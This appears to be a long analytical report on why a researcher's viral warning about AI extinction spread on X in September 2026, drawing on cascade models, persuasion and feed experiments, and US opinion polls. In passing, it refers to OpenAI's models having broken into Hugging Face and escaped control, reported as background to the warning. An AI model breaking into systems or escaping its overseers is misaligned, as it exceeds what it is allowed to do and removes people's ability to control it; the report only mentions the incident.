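Structural virality is the average number of steps between any two people in the tree of who got the item from whom. Among ten people, the average is 1.8 steps if one person passes a post directly to the other nine, and about 3.7 if they pass it along in a single chain. As more people are reached, the average stays close to 2 for a direct broadcast but keeps rising for a chain.

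Goel and colleagues found popular items that spread through a single broadcast, others that spread from person to person, and every mixture in between. But structural virality was usually low, and hardly higher in large cascades than in small ones. An item's popularity depended mostly on the size of its largest single broadcast. So even a post with 100 million views may have reached most of its viewers through a few very large accounts rather than from person to person. However, the data came from before Twitter ranked feeds by engagement. A ranked feed can broadcast a post to millions of strangers without any large account reposting it, and the follower graph doesn't record that.

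### Chance

Luck probably explains some of the difference in how far warnings spread. We normally can't tell how much, because each post has only one history. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts got round this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006) by running the same market several times.

In one experiment, 14,341 people visited a website where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. All the worlds had the same songs and began with no downloads, so any difference between them had to come from who happened to arrive first and what they chose.

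When people could see what others had downloaded, the popular songs became more popular, and it was harder to predict which songs would succeed. Both effects grew when the website listed the songs in order of downloads. The best songs, judged by what visitors chose on their own, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could rank almost anywhere. "Lockdown" by the band 52metro ranked 26th out of 48 when people chose independently. Among the groups who could see downloads, it came first in one and 40th in another.

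If warnings behave like songs, very dull ones will always fail and very good ones will usually find some audience, but for the rest, a few early reposts could decide whether a warning gets 1 million views or 100 million. The comparison is imperfect because downloading a free song says little about the listener, while endorsing a claim that AI may kill everyone can affect someone's reputation. X also has no single public chart, though its visible counters and a feed that promotes posts with more reactions have a similar effect.

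### How alarm grows beyond the post

None of this explains why senators and television presenters took up the warning. Roger Kasperson and colleagues (1988) offered a general account of this in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, which set out to explain why some hazards that experts consider minor cause great public concern while others that experts consider serious cause little. Amplification in their sense includes growth in how worried people are and in what they do about it, as well as in the size of the audience.

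In the social amplification of risk framework, an event sends out signals about a danger, which "stations" such as scientists, reporters, campaigners, officials and friends receive and pass on. Each station selects some details, drops others and adds an interpretation. Alarm tends to grow when coverage is heavy, when experts disagree in public and when the presentation is dramatic. People's responses then lead to new laws, lawsuits, falling share prices or distrust of an entire industry, and these effects may spread far from the original event. Stations can also weaken a signal. A standard example is indoor radon, which most householders ignored even though it causes lung cancer.

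An event can also matter more for what it seems to foretell than for the damage it does. Kasperson and colleagues call this its signal value. OpenAI's models killed nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, but people could take the incident as a sign that the companies were losing control. Coxon, who had worked on the inside, then interpreted that sign in his post, which his colleagues, reporters and politicians passed on with their own additions. The demand that Anthropic delay its stock market listing is the sort of secondary effect the framework describes.

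The framework is better at describing how a warning spread than at predicting whether one will. It would have described Sharma's post just as well, as a signal that the stations let fade. It also works best with an agreed estimate of the danger, against which to judge whether the public is overreacting. For AI, experts' estimates range from almost zero to more than 50%, so whether society has amplified the risk or played it down depends on which expert is right.

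The availability cascade, which Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein described in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), is a more specific mechanism. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Public discussion of a danger brings it to mind more easily, so more people consider it likely and talk about it, which reinforces the effect. Some people join in because they take others' concern as evidence of the danger, and some because they want to avoid looking callous or foolish, whatever they privately think. Kuran and Sunstein also describe "availability entrepreneurs", who understand this process and deliberately try to start it. Their main example was Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State beside a buried chemical waste dump. They argued that public alarm there was far out of proportion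 to the evidence of harm and helped bring about a costly federal clean-up law.

In 1992, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch set out a simple mathematical model of the informational part of this, called the information cascade. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and each person has a private hint that is right two times out of three. People give their opinions one after another and hear the earlier ones. The first two people follow their own hints. If both say the claim is true, the third should agree even if his own hint points the other way, because two hints outweigh one. Everyone after him is in the same position, so their endorsements add no evidence to the first two.

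The first two people are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9. Once they agree, the whole crowd has a one in five chance of being wrong. The cascade looks the same whether the claim is true or false. It would help if more people reported what they know for themselves. Coxon's colleagues at Anthropic did some of this when they backed him, though people who work in the same building and read the same papers don't have fully independent hints. People who reposted him because everybody else had done so added almost no information.

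### Timing, wording, large accounts or luck?

Coxon attributed the reach of his post to timing, and so did Lichtenberg. By September 2026 the public was receptive to warnings, at least about AI's side effects. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that he cites, 77% of respondents worried that data centres would raise electricity rates. Timing may have been necessary, but it can't have been sufficient, because other well-timed warnings spread less. The July letter from AI company employees, whose signatories included founders of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, drew much less attention, even though it came after the models had escaped. Sharma's post also got far fewer views than Leike's, although it came almost two years later, when people were more hostile to the industry.

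Wording explains the difference less well. Sharma's post had about one repost for every 200 views. At an early count, Coxon's had 123 times as many views but only 26 times as many reposts, so each viewer was about a fifth as likely to repost it. If Coxon's post had spread mainly because its words moved people more, one would expect its viewers to be more likely to repost it. This comparison isn't decisive, because a post that reaches tens of millions of strangers will have many viewers who don't care about AI, and Sharma's smaller audience was probably more interested in the subject. Wording could also have mattered in other ways, such as by giving reporters a line to quote. A proper test would show randomly chosen users different versions of the same warning from the same author.

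The same comparison favours explanations that account for Coxon getting nearly five times as many views per repost. Reposts by large accounts would have that effect, but so would a generous ranking by X or heavy press coverage, and the public totals don't separate the three. A minute-by-minute record of views, compared with the times of reposts by the largest accounts and the first news stories, could partly separate them. If large accounts were responsible, views should jump just after they reposted. That still wouldn't explain why those accounts chose this post, which may have been because of its timing or wording.

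Luck is the hardest explanation to test, because nobody can repeat the same resignation under the same conditions. It is also compatible with all the other explanations. In the branching model, wording changes how many viewers repost, large accounts change how many views a repost brings, and a receptive public could raise both. If together they bring R close to 1, a chance event in the first hour can determine how far the warning spreads. More attempts also raise the chance that at least one warning takes off. Lichtenberg counts Coxon's as at least the fifth prominent resignation or collective warning since 2023. If each of the five had an independent one-in-ten chance of taking off, there was a 41% chance that at least one would.

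Later warnings could provide better evidence than anything about Coxon's post of whether it spread because of timing or luck. If it spread because of the public mood, similar posts by other departing researchers should also draw unusually large audiences while that mood lasts. If it was mostly luck, nearly all of them should get no more than a few million views.

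## Does seeing an alarming post change what people believe?

People who saw Jacob Coxon's warning were probably more worried about AI afterwards than people who didn't, but they may also have been more worried beforehand, since X shows users posts that resemble those they have reacted to. To find out whether a message changes minds, researchers randomly choose who sees it, so that those who see it and those who don't are alike on average in everything else, and then ask both groups the same questions. Nobody randomly chose who would see Coxon's post, but researchers have run such experiments on other warnings about AI and on whole social media feeds.

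### Experiments with extinction messages

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments run between February and June 2024, with 10,800 American and British participants in total. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation, or about its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they differed in content but not in tone.

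Participants then rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various outcomes. On a scale from 1 to 5, those who had read the extinction headlines rated catastrophic outcomes 0.28 points higher than the control group in the first experiment and 0.25 points higher in the third. This is equivalent to about one reader in four moving up one point and nobody else moving. The third experiment also used a scale from 1 to 10, on which the rise was only 0.31 points, which could easily be due to chance given that Hoes and Gilardi were testing 69 hypotheses.

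The question doesn't separate what AI could do from what it will do, so someone might believe that AI could kill everyone while still thinking it almost certainly won't. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this and added separate questions about likelihood and impact, but the consistent effect was on how capable people thought AI was. In the first experiment, the extinction headlines also raised ratings for immediate harms by 0.18 points. Perhaps the headlines partly just gave people the impression that AI is powerful.

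Critics often argue that extinction warnings distract the public from the harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of this. In their second experiment, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale, but in the third and largest experiment, those who had read them rated it slightly higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All groups considered immediate harms more likely than catastrophe. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on humanlike descriptions of AI, notes that this is evidence about individuals. Extinction warnings could still draw regulators' and funders' limited time and money away from present harms.

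Longer texts seem to have stronger effects on some beliefs. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of 97 Americans before and after they read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks. It reports Bayes factors, which measure how many times better the data fit a change than no change. Participants came to see AI's effect on society as worse (Bayes factor about 147,000) and lost confidence in safety testing (37). The result was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, the question closest to Coxon's warning.

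This part of the study had no control group. Everyone also answered one set of questions about safety testing before the reading and a different set afterward, so a more pessimistic second set could explain some of the change. The other 718 participants read neutral texts about AI, and about half of them got a version with humanlike language, such as a reference to how the models "think". That language made almost no difference to their views, so a warning's claims probably matter more than whether it describes AI as if it were a person.

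AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a more informal poll that asked for probabilities directly. About 500 Americans estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven short arguments, and estimated it again. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points: 20% of participants raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. One of the eleven arguments was a decoy that said only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. Participants found it more compelling than most of the real ones, so their judgments of which arguments were compelling may not mean much.

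In an earlier, much smaller round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. On X, counterarguments appear in the replies directly beneath a warning, so a post that draws many replies could persuade fewer of the people who read the replies.

The least effective argument was that experts gave extinction a substantial chance, such as 5%. One commenter on the results suggested that it lowered some people's estimates because they had started higher, and the median participant had started at 11%. If this is right, Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% may have alarmed people who had never considered the question, while slightly reassuring some who had already thought about it.

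People who already know the subject seem less likely to change their minds. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts became slightly more concerned after reading texts about AI safety, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. In Kestin and Soares's *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 89 people at Harvard answered questions before and after an hour-long event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. It rose by 12 points among people who had heard only a little about the subject, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. But the study had no control group, the audience had chosen to come, and Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the book. Some people may have given higher estimates because they felt they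 were expected to.

Some campaigners think talking about extinction is a mistake. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that reminders of death make people defensive, so they dismiss the message. In October 2025, they showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages about AI and asked which message in each set was the most compelling and which the least. Of the six themes tested, extinction did worst, while jobs and children did best. This is good evidence that extinction is a poor slogan for a petition, but a message can be less compelling than others and still change some minds. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines did have an effect, which suggests that people don't simply dismiss warnings of extinction.

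A warning's effect may also depend on the emotion it arouses. In two online experiments in the United States, the economist Stefanie Stantcheva and her co-authors showed people videos designed to produce positive or negative emotions. Anger changed views on trade, immigration, redistribution and climate policy much more than fear did, though the result may not extend to AI. Coxon's post could have aroused either fear of extinction or anger at the companies.

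### Experiments on whole feeds

During the 2020 US election, Meta let academics run experiments on consenting users of Facebook and Instagram. In *Reshares on social media amplify political news but do not detectably affect beliefs or opinions* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues studied about 23,000 Facebook users and removed all reshared posts from the feeds of a randomly chosen group for three months. Those users saw much less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, and ended up knowing less about the news, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. Reshares had apparently informed people without changing their opinions. In the same way, millions of people might learn from a viral warning that a researcher had resigned over the risk of extinction without thinking extinction any more likely.

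Guess and colleagues also ran an experiment that replaced ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones. People used the platforms less and saw a different mix of political content, but again their attitudes did not measurably change. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues found something similar in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. When they substantially reduced how much people saw from sources that shared their politics, people also saw less uncivil content but did not become less polarized.

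Experiments on X have found changes in attitudes. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid American users to use either the ranked or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Of the 4,965 people who finished the study, about 1,200 had been using the chronological feed beforehand. Among these, the ones who switched to the ranked feed moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on policy and current events, compared with those who stayed on the chronological feed. That shift would take someone from the middle of the range of opinion to about the 55th percentile. The people who switched also became 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. People who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one hardly changed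 their opinions.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed feeds on X more selectively. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users who identified as Democrats or Republicans installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. Software picked out political posts strongly hostile to the other party or to democratic norms. For a week, some users saw about 91% fewer of these posts than a control group, and others saw about 23% more.

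The day after the experiment, participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts raised their ratings by 2.1 points, and seeing more lowered them by 2.5 points. Piccardi and colleagues say Americans' feelings towards the other party have typically taken about three years to change this much. Three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

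The hostile posts also changed people's emotions, but only briefly. When the extension asked users how they felt while scrolling, those who saw more hostile posts rated their anger about 5 points higher out of 100. In the survey the day after the experiment, there was no significant difference in emotions. Someone frightened by Coxon's post might similarly have felt much the same as usual the next day, even if it had changed their beliefs.

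### Why only some changes to a feed change opinions

The Meta experiments found no effect, though with about 23,000 people they could easily have detected a shift as large as the one Gauthier and colleagues found on X. A better explanation than sample size is that Guess and colleagues took away something people had already been seeing for years. Switching off the ranked feed on X had no effect either.

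Gauthier and colleagues found a plausible reason for this. People who switched to the ranked feed began to follow accounts it showed them, particularly those of conservative activists. As a result, even their chronological feeds came to contain 60% more posts from conservative accounts. People who left the ranked feed kept following the accounts they had found there, so they still saw much of what had persuaded them. Those who had originally chosen the chronological feed may also have been different kinds of people. The result held after Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other characteristics, but they couldn't rule out differences in personality.

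The experiments also measured different things. Guess and colleagues asked about polarization and other political attitudes, many of them long-standing. Switching feeds on X didn't change which party people identified with either. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues shift faster than political identities. Most people have probably thought much less about whether AI will kill everyone than about which party they support, so their views on AI should be easier to change, and the changes should be easier to reverse.

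Piccardi and colleagues changed how people felt about the other party in only a week, which is usually hard to do. They probably succeeded because they selected posts for their hostility. A chronological feed changes thousands of posts at once, which may push people in opposite directions. By this reasoning, someone whose feed filled up with warnings about AI should be more likely to change their mind than someone who just saw more news.

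The Facebook and Instagram results may also be unusual because of when the experiments took place. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the experiments did not test its normal ranked feeds. Milli and colleagues also note that changing a few people's feeds cannot show how ranking affects what everyone else writes. If researchers learn from Coxon's success that an alarming resignation attracts a huge audience, they may write more such posts, and an experiment on individual feeds would miss the effect of those extra posts.

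### How exposure could become belief

People tend to find a claim more believable when they have seen or heard it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino first demonstrated it in 1977. They asked students to rate the truth of 60 plausible statements on three occasions, two weeks apart. Twenty of the statements appeared every time, and their average rating rose from 4.2 to 4.6 to 4.7 on a 7-point scale. Ratings for statements that were not repeated stayed about the same. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth.

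Gordon Pennycook, Tyrone Cannon and David Rand (2018) found that seeing a false news headline once made people more likely to think it accurate, even a week later. Repetition did not make absurd statements, such as "the earth is a perfect square", more believable, though later research with more repetitions found a small effect even for these. So repeating a warning may do little to persuade someone who considers human extinction absurd, but may have more effect on someone who is unsure. People who quote a warning to mock it also contribute to this repetition.

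Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1973) tested the availability heuristic by reading people lists of names. One list had 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had famous men and less famous women. Most listeners wrongly thought the list had more people of the sex with the famous names, because those names were easier to remember. Trippenbach and colleagues use the heuristic to explain why stories about teenagers who killed themselves after talking to chatbots alarm people, but they don't test this explanation.

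Extinction is harder to picture, which could make warnings about it backfire. Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues (1985) told students about an illness that was supposedly spreading on their campus. Some read that it caused familiar symptoms such as headaches and muscle aches, and others that it caused obscure ones such as an inflamed liver. Compared with students who only read about the symptoms, those who also tried to imagine having them thought they were more likely to catch the illness if the symptoms were familiar, and less likely if they were obscure. A reader who tries to picture how AI would kill everyone, and can't, might likewise conclude that it won't happen. OpenAI's escaped models gave people something easier to imagine, although what they did was far from causing extinction.

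A high count of likes or reposts may look like an endorsement by thousands of people. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor (2013) tested whether earlier votes influence later ones on a news website where readers voted comments up or down. They randomly gave some of about 100,000 new comments one fake upvote and others one fake downvote. Comments with a fake upvote were 32% more likely than unaltered comments to get an upvote from the next reader, and their final scores were 25% higher on average. Fake downvotes had no lasting effect because other readers corrected them.

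Mufan Luo, Jeffrey Hancock and David Markowitz tested belief more directly than votes can, by showing people news headlines with different numbers of Facebook likes. People found headlines with many likes more credible, whether the headlines were true or false. Posts in the ranked feeds that Gauthier and colleagues examined had about 13,000 likes on average, so the 790,000 on Coxon's opening post would have stood out even to people used to seeing popular posts. But nobody seems to have tested whether a high like count makes a claim as extreme as human extinction more believable, and some readers may take a very high count as a sign of hype.

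### From experiments to one post

Seeing a post once on X probably changes beliefs less than the survey experiments did. Survey participants are paid to read the message, and Hou and colleagues excluded people who did badly on a comprehension test, while a view on X may be only a glance. But Hoes and Gilardi's headlines lacked much of what might have made Coxon's post persuasive: a real person had given up a job, his colleagues backed him in public, and the story stayed in the news for days.

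The feed experiments are an even looser guide to the effect of a single post, because they measured the combined effect of many. Piccardi and colleagues showed some participants about 11 extra hostile posts a day, or 76 over the week, and those participants' feelings cooled by 2.5 degrees. If every post contributed equally, each accounted for about 0.03 degrees. An unusual post about an unfamiliar danger could well have a larger effect than another insult to Republicans or Democrats, but the calculation suggests that the effects in these experiments may depend heavily on repetition.

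Even a post that millions of people read may have little direct effect on national opinion. Suppose 20 million of the roughly 270 million US adults read Coxon's post, and it raised their estimates of the risk by 1.3 percentage points, as the arguments in the AI Impacts poll did. The national average would rise by about 0.1 points, too little for an ordinary poll to detect. If the post were five times as persuasive, the average would rise by only about half a point. Any large change in public opinion would have to come mostly from news coverage, conversations and other events.

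A small average effect can still matter if it is concentrated in a few people. If one in a hundred of those 20 million readers became seriously worried and nobody else changed their mind, 200,000 people would be newly worried. A poll would miss a change that small, but senators' staff might notice if some of those people called.

### How quickly persuasion fades

Hoes and Gilardi, Hou and colleagues, and AI Impacts all measured beliefs soon after people read the messages, so we don't know from these studies what those people believed a month later. Research on other subjects suggests that much of the effect would have faded by then.

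Alan Gerber and colleagues (2011) worked with Texas governor Rick Perry's campaign to test about $2 million of television and radio advertising. They randomly chose when the television advertisements began in each area and how many ran, while pollsters interviewed about 1,000 voters a day. The advertisements substantially increased support for Perry, but the effect largely disappeared within about a week.

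The effects of arguments can last longer. Alexander Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby (2018) had people read newspaper opinion pieces, which moved their views on the subject by about half a point on a seven-point scale. The effect was still detectable a month later. Perhaps readers could remember the reasons in the pieces, while the advertisements only brought the candidate to mind for a while. If so, people who read an interview in which Coxon explained his reasoning should stay persuaded longer than those who only glanced at his post.

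The effect of repetition also fades. Emma Henderson, Daniel Simons and Dale Barr (2021) found that people rated repeated statements 0.68 points higher than new ones on a seven-point scale immediately after first seeing the repeated statements, 0.27 points higher after a week and 0.14 points higher after a month.

The effect of a viral post after a month depends heavily on how quickly it fades. If a post raises a reader's estimate of the risk by 4 percentage points and the effect halves every week, only 0.2 points are left after 30 days. If it halves every month, 2 points are left. Continued news coverage can make up for the loss. If coverage adds half a point each day and the total halves every week, the increase levels off at about 5 points until the coverage stops.

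Anyone who followed Coxon or Hubinger after reading Coxon's post would probably keep seeing new warnings long after that post had disappeared from other people's feeds.

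## Did public fear of extinction rise after September 2026?

The polls don't show whether Jacob Coxon's post made Americans more afraid of extinction. Many were afraid in the weeks after it, but many had been afraid before, and no pollster seems to have asked the same question about extinction shortly before and after 8 September 2026. Two pollsters repeated broader questions about the harm AI does. One found a small rise that could be due to chance, and the other found a slight fall.

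### The polls before and after the post

YouGov, which has the longest polling series, asks Americans how concerned they are about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* gives the 2023 figures by ideology. At the end of 2024, 36% of all adults were very or somewhat concerned, according to MarketingProfs. That share rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June (YouGov, 2025) and was 45% in spring 2026 (YouGov, 2026).

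Other pollsters used their own questions. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a poll by Yahoo News and YouGov in October 2025. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll by the magazine The Argument, taken about three months before Coxon resigned.

The London firm Public First interviewed Americans for Politico five to seven days after the post. Interfax's *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество* gives the full range of answers, and Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) breaks them down by 2024 vote. Reuters and Ipsos finished a four-day poll on 20 September, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent*. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed on 30 September.

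| Poll | Interviews | US sample | Question, shortened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 2023 | Adults | How concerned are you that AI will end the human race? | Concerned: 42% of liberals, 45% of conservatives |
| YouGov | 27 Nov–3 Dec 2024 | 1,110 adults | Same | 36% concerned |
| YouGov | March 2025 | Adults | Same | 37% concerned |
| YouGov | 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | Same | 43% concerned |
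| Yahoo/YouGov | October 2025 | 1,770 adults | How likely is AI to destroy humanity? | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| YouGov | 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | How concerned are you that AI will end the human race? | 45% concerned |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |
| YouGov | 2026, probably published in early or mid-September | Adults | How concerned are you that AI will end the human race? | Concerned: 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |
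| Politico/Public First | 13–15 Sept 2026 | 2,064 adults | How great is the risk that AI will destroy humanity? | 63% at least a moderate risk |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 Sept 2026 | 1,277 adults | Is AI having a positive or negative effect on society? | 39% negative |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 Sept 2026 | Adults | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 73% concerned |

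### How wording moves the answer

Most of the differences between pollsters probably come from what they asked. Treated as a single series, these polls would show fear halving between October 2025 and June 2026, more than doubling by the middle of September, and then rising another ten points in two weeks. The figure for YouGov's own question rose by only two points between June 2025 and April 2026.

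The Argument and Yahoo both asked how likely the outcome was, but one got 27% and the other 53%. Some people may take "destroy humanity" to include ruining civilisation or making life less human, while "extinct" has only one meaning. The Argument also polled only registered voters, but that seems unlikely to explain a 26-point gap.

A rise in concern on YouGov's question needn't mean that anyone has raised their estimate of the risk, because the question doesn't separate how likely people think extinction is from how bad they think it would be. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% may reasonably be very concerned, because everyone would die. Someone else may think extinction is likely but so far off that they don't worry about it.

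The headline figure from Politico's poll depends on which answers are counted. In the poll, 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk, 26% a moderate risk, 15% a very low risk and 7% none, while 15% didn't know. The 63% in the table combines the first three groups. Leaving out the "moderate" group would lower it to 37%, while adding the "very low" group would raise it to 78%. We also don't know what probability people had in mind when they chose "moderate". Someone who puts the risk at 10% could honestly pick either "moderate" or "significant".

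Quinnipiac's question is even easier to agree with. It asked about concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten" human survival, and someone who thinks AI almost certainly won't kill everyone can still say yes. Hardly anyone declined to answer Quinnipiac's question, whereas 18% of YouGov's respondents in April said they weren't sure. Excluding people without an opinion from both polls raises YouGov's figure to about 54% and Quinnipiac's to about 74%, which narrows the gap from 28 points to about 20.

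Even small changes in a question's wording can affect the answers. In February and March 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 people how concerned they were that "a technology" would end the human race, and 41% were concerned. A month later, 45% were concerned that AI would. AI is a technology, so anyone who fears that AI will end the human race should also fear that a technology will. Chance could explain the four-point gap, but naming AI may also bring a particular danger to mind.

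### Testing the change

Polls can show whether opinion changed after an event if they ask similar samples the same question before and after it, and if the change is larger than chance differences between the samples. In September, Reuters and Ipsos found that 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August and the highest figure since they began asking in March.

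Suppose the August poll also had 1,277 respondents. The standard error, which measures how much the gap between two such polls typically varies by chance, is

√(0.39 × 0.61 / 1,277 + 0.36 × 0.64 / 1,277) ≈ 0.019

or 1.9 percentage points. The rise of 3 points is therefore about 1.6 standard errors. If opinion hadn't changed at all, a gap at least this large in one direction or the other would still appear about 12% of the time. Researchers usually want that figure below 5%, which requires a gap of about two standard errors. The data fit anything from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 7.

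Rounding adds to the uncertainty. The unrounded results could have been 38.5% and 36.4%, a rise of only about 2 points, or 39.4% and 35.5%, a rise of nearly 4. Weighting, which pollsters use to make a sample resemble the population, usually adds more uncertainty. In April, YouGov reported a margin of error of 3.8 points, while the simple formula, which ignores weighting, gives 3.0 for a sample of that size. A similar adjustment would cut the Reuters/Ipsos rise to about 1.2 standard errors.

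The September figure is the highest so far, but that isn't strong evidence of a rise either. If Ipsos had asked the question seven times and opinion had never moved, the latest result would still be the highest about one time in seven.

The rise may still be real, because a poll of this size can easily miss a change of 3 points. Ipsos would have needed about 4,100 people in each poll to have a four in five chance of detecting a change that size, and about 150,000 to detect a change of half a point. Judging by the experiments on messages about extinction, the direct effect of Coxon's post on national opinion could well have been as small as half a point.

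Answers to Quinnipiac's repeated question moved slightly the other way. In September, 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported 55% in March, and a two-point fall could easily be due to chance. The larger change came earlier, with the March figure up from 44% the year before, according to HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds*.

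Neither question measures fear of extinction directly. Ipsos asked about the effect AI is having now, and Quinnipiac about everyday life. Someone could read Coxon's post, become seriously worried that AI will kill everyone, and still answer that AI helps them now with tasks such as email.

Asking the same people twice would measure the change more precisely. Before the post, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,241 people many of the same questions in late winter and again in summer. Suppose that between two such rounds, 8% of these people switched to a negative view of AI and 5% switched away from one. The net rise would again be 3 points, but the standard error would be only √((0.08 + 0.05 − 0.03²) / 1,241), or about 1 point, because most people would have given the same answer both times and added no noise. The rise would then be almost three standard errors. A third round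 in late September would have been much more informative than any of the polls in the table.

### Fear was rising before September

YouGov's figure rose by 9 points between December 2024 and April 2026. Chance is a poor explanation for this rise, which is about 4.3 standard errors by the simple formula and more than 3 after allowing for weighting. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), which uses a survey from June 2026, found that Americans had also become more concerned about AI in daily life over the years. If fear of extinction was higher in late September than in April, it might simply have kept rising at the same pace.

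The trend since 2023 is less steady. That year, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned, so the national figure was probably in the forties unless moderates were very different. The 45% in April 2026 may therefore have been a return to the 2023 level after a dip. The open letter calling for a pause came out in 2023, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google the same year. Perhaps those warnings raised fear and the effect faded, but we would need a figure from before 2023 to tell.

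YouGov's 2026 figures by ideology could have been the most useful evidence about September, but it isn't clear whether the interviews came before or after the post. YouGov seems to number its articles roughly in order. The article with these figures is numbered after a report on a poll of 28–31 August and shortly before *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, which discusses the warnings of "this week", so it probably appeared in the first half of September. Pollsters need time to write up results, so the interviews may well have taken place before Coxon resigned, too early for his post to affect them. Even if they took place afterwards, the figures are compared with those from 2023, and most of the change could have happened at any time in those three years.

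Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* reported in November 2026 that two worries about AI had entered the ten greatest fears of Americans in Chapman University's annual survey. The interviews took place from 7 to 21 April, before the September warnings, so the result can't show their effect. It doesn't show an earlier rise either, because the survey had never included these questions before.

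No American pollster seems to have repeated a question about extinction in October or November. In Russia, 59% of 1,800 adults interviewed on 3–6 November thought fears of AI escaping human control were justified, and 31% thought them exaggerated, according to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026). There is no earlier result to compare this with, and fearing a loss of control over AI does not necessarily mean fearing extinction.

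### The party gap

Liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023. By 2026, YouGov found that concern among liberals had risen 19 points to 61%, while concern among conservatives had hardly changed, from 45% to 44%. If about a quarter of adults are liberals, their change alone would raise the national figure by about 5 points. Some of the rise among liberals may come from changes in who identifies as liberal.

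A gap between the parties probably existed before Coxon's post. In February and March 2026, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans told YouGov they were concerned about "a technology" ending the human race. Democrats had also become more worried about AI's effect on the environment. About two-thirds were very or extremely concerned, up from about half in 2025, according to an Associated Press poll that Common Dreams describes. About four in ten Republicans felt the same. Liberals may fear extinction partly because they have a worse opinion of AI in general.

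The size of the gap between the parties depends on the question. In Politico's poll, 70% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Blaze Media reports that 17% of voters on each side chose the most fearful answer, that destruction was almost certain. The two sides differed mainly over the next answer, a significant risk, which 26% of voters on the left and 17% on the right chose.

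A few days later, Democrats and Republicans differed much more on whether the risks of AI were "very serious". YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans said they were. Yet CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which reports a poll of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, found that views of AI didn't closely follow party. People who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways. Perhaps Republicans are nearly as willing as Democrats to say that AI could do terrible harm, but less willing to call the danger serious when their party's president has just dismissed it.

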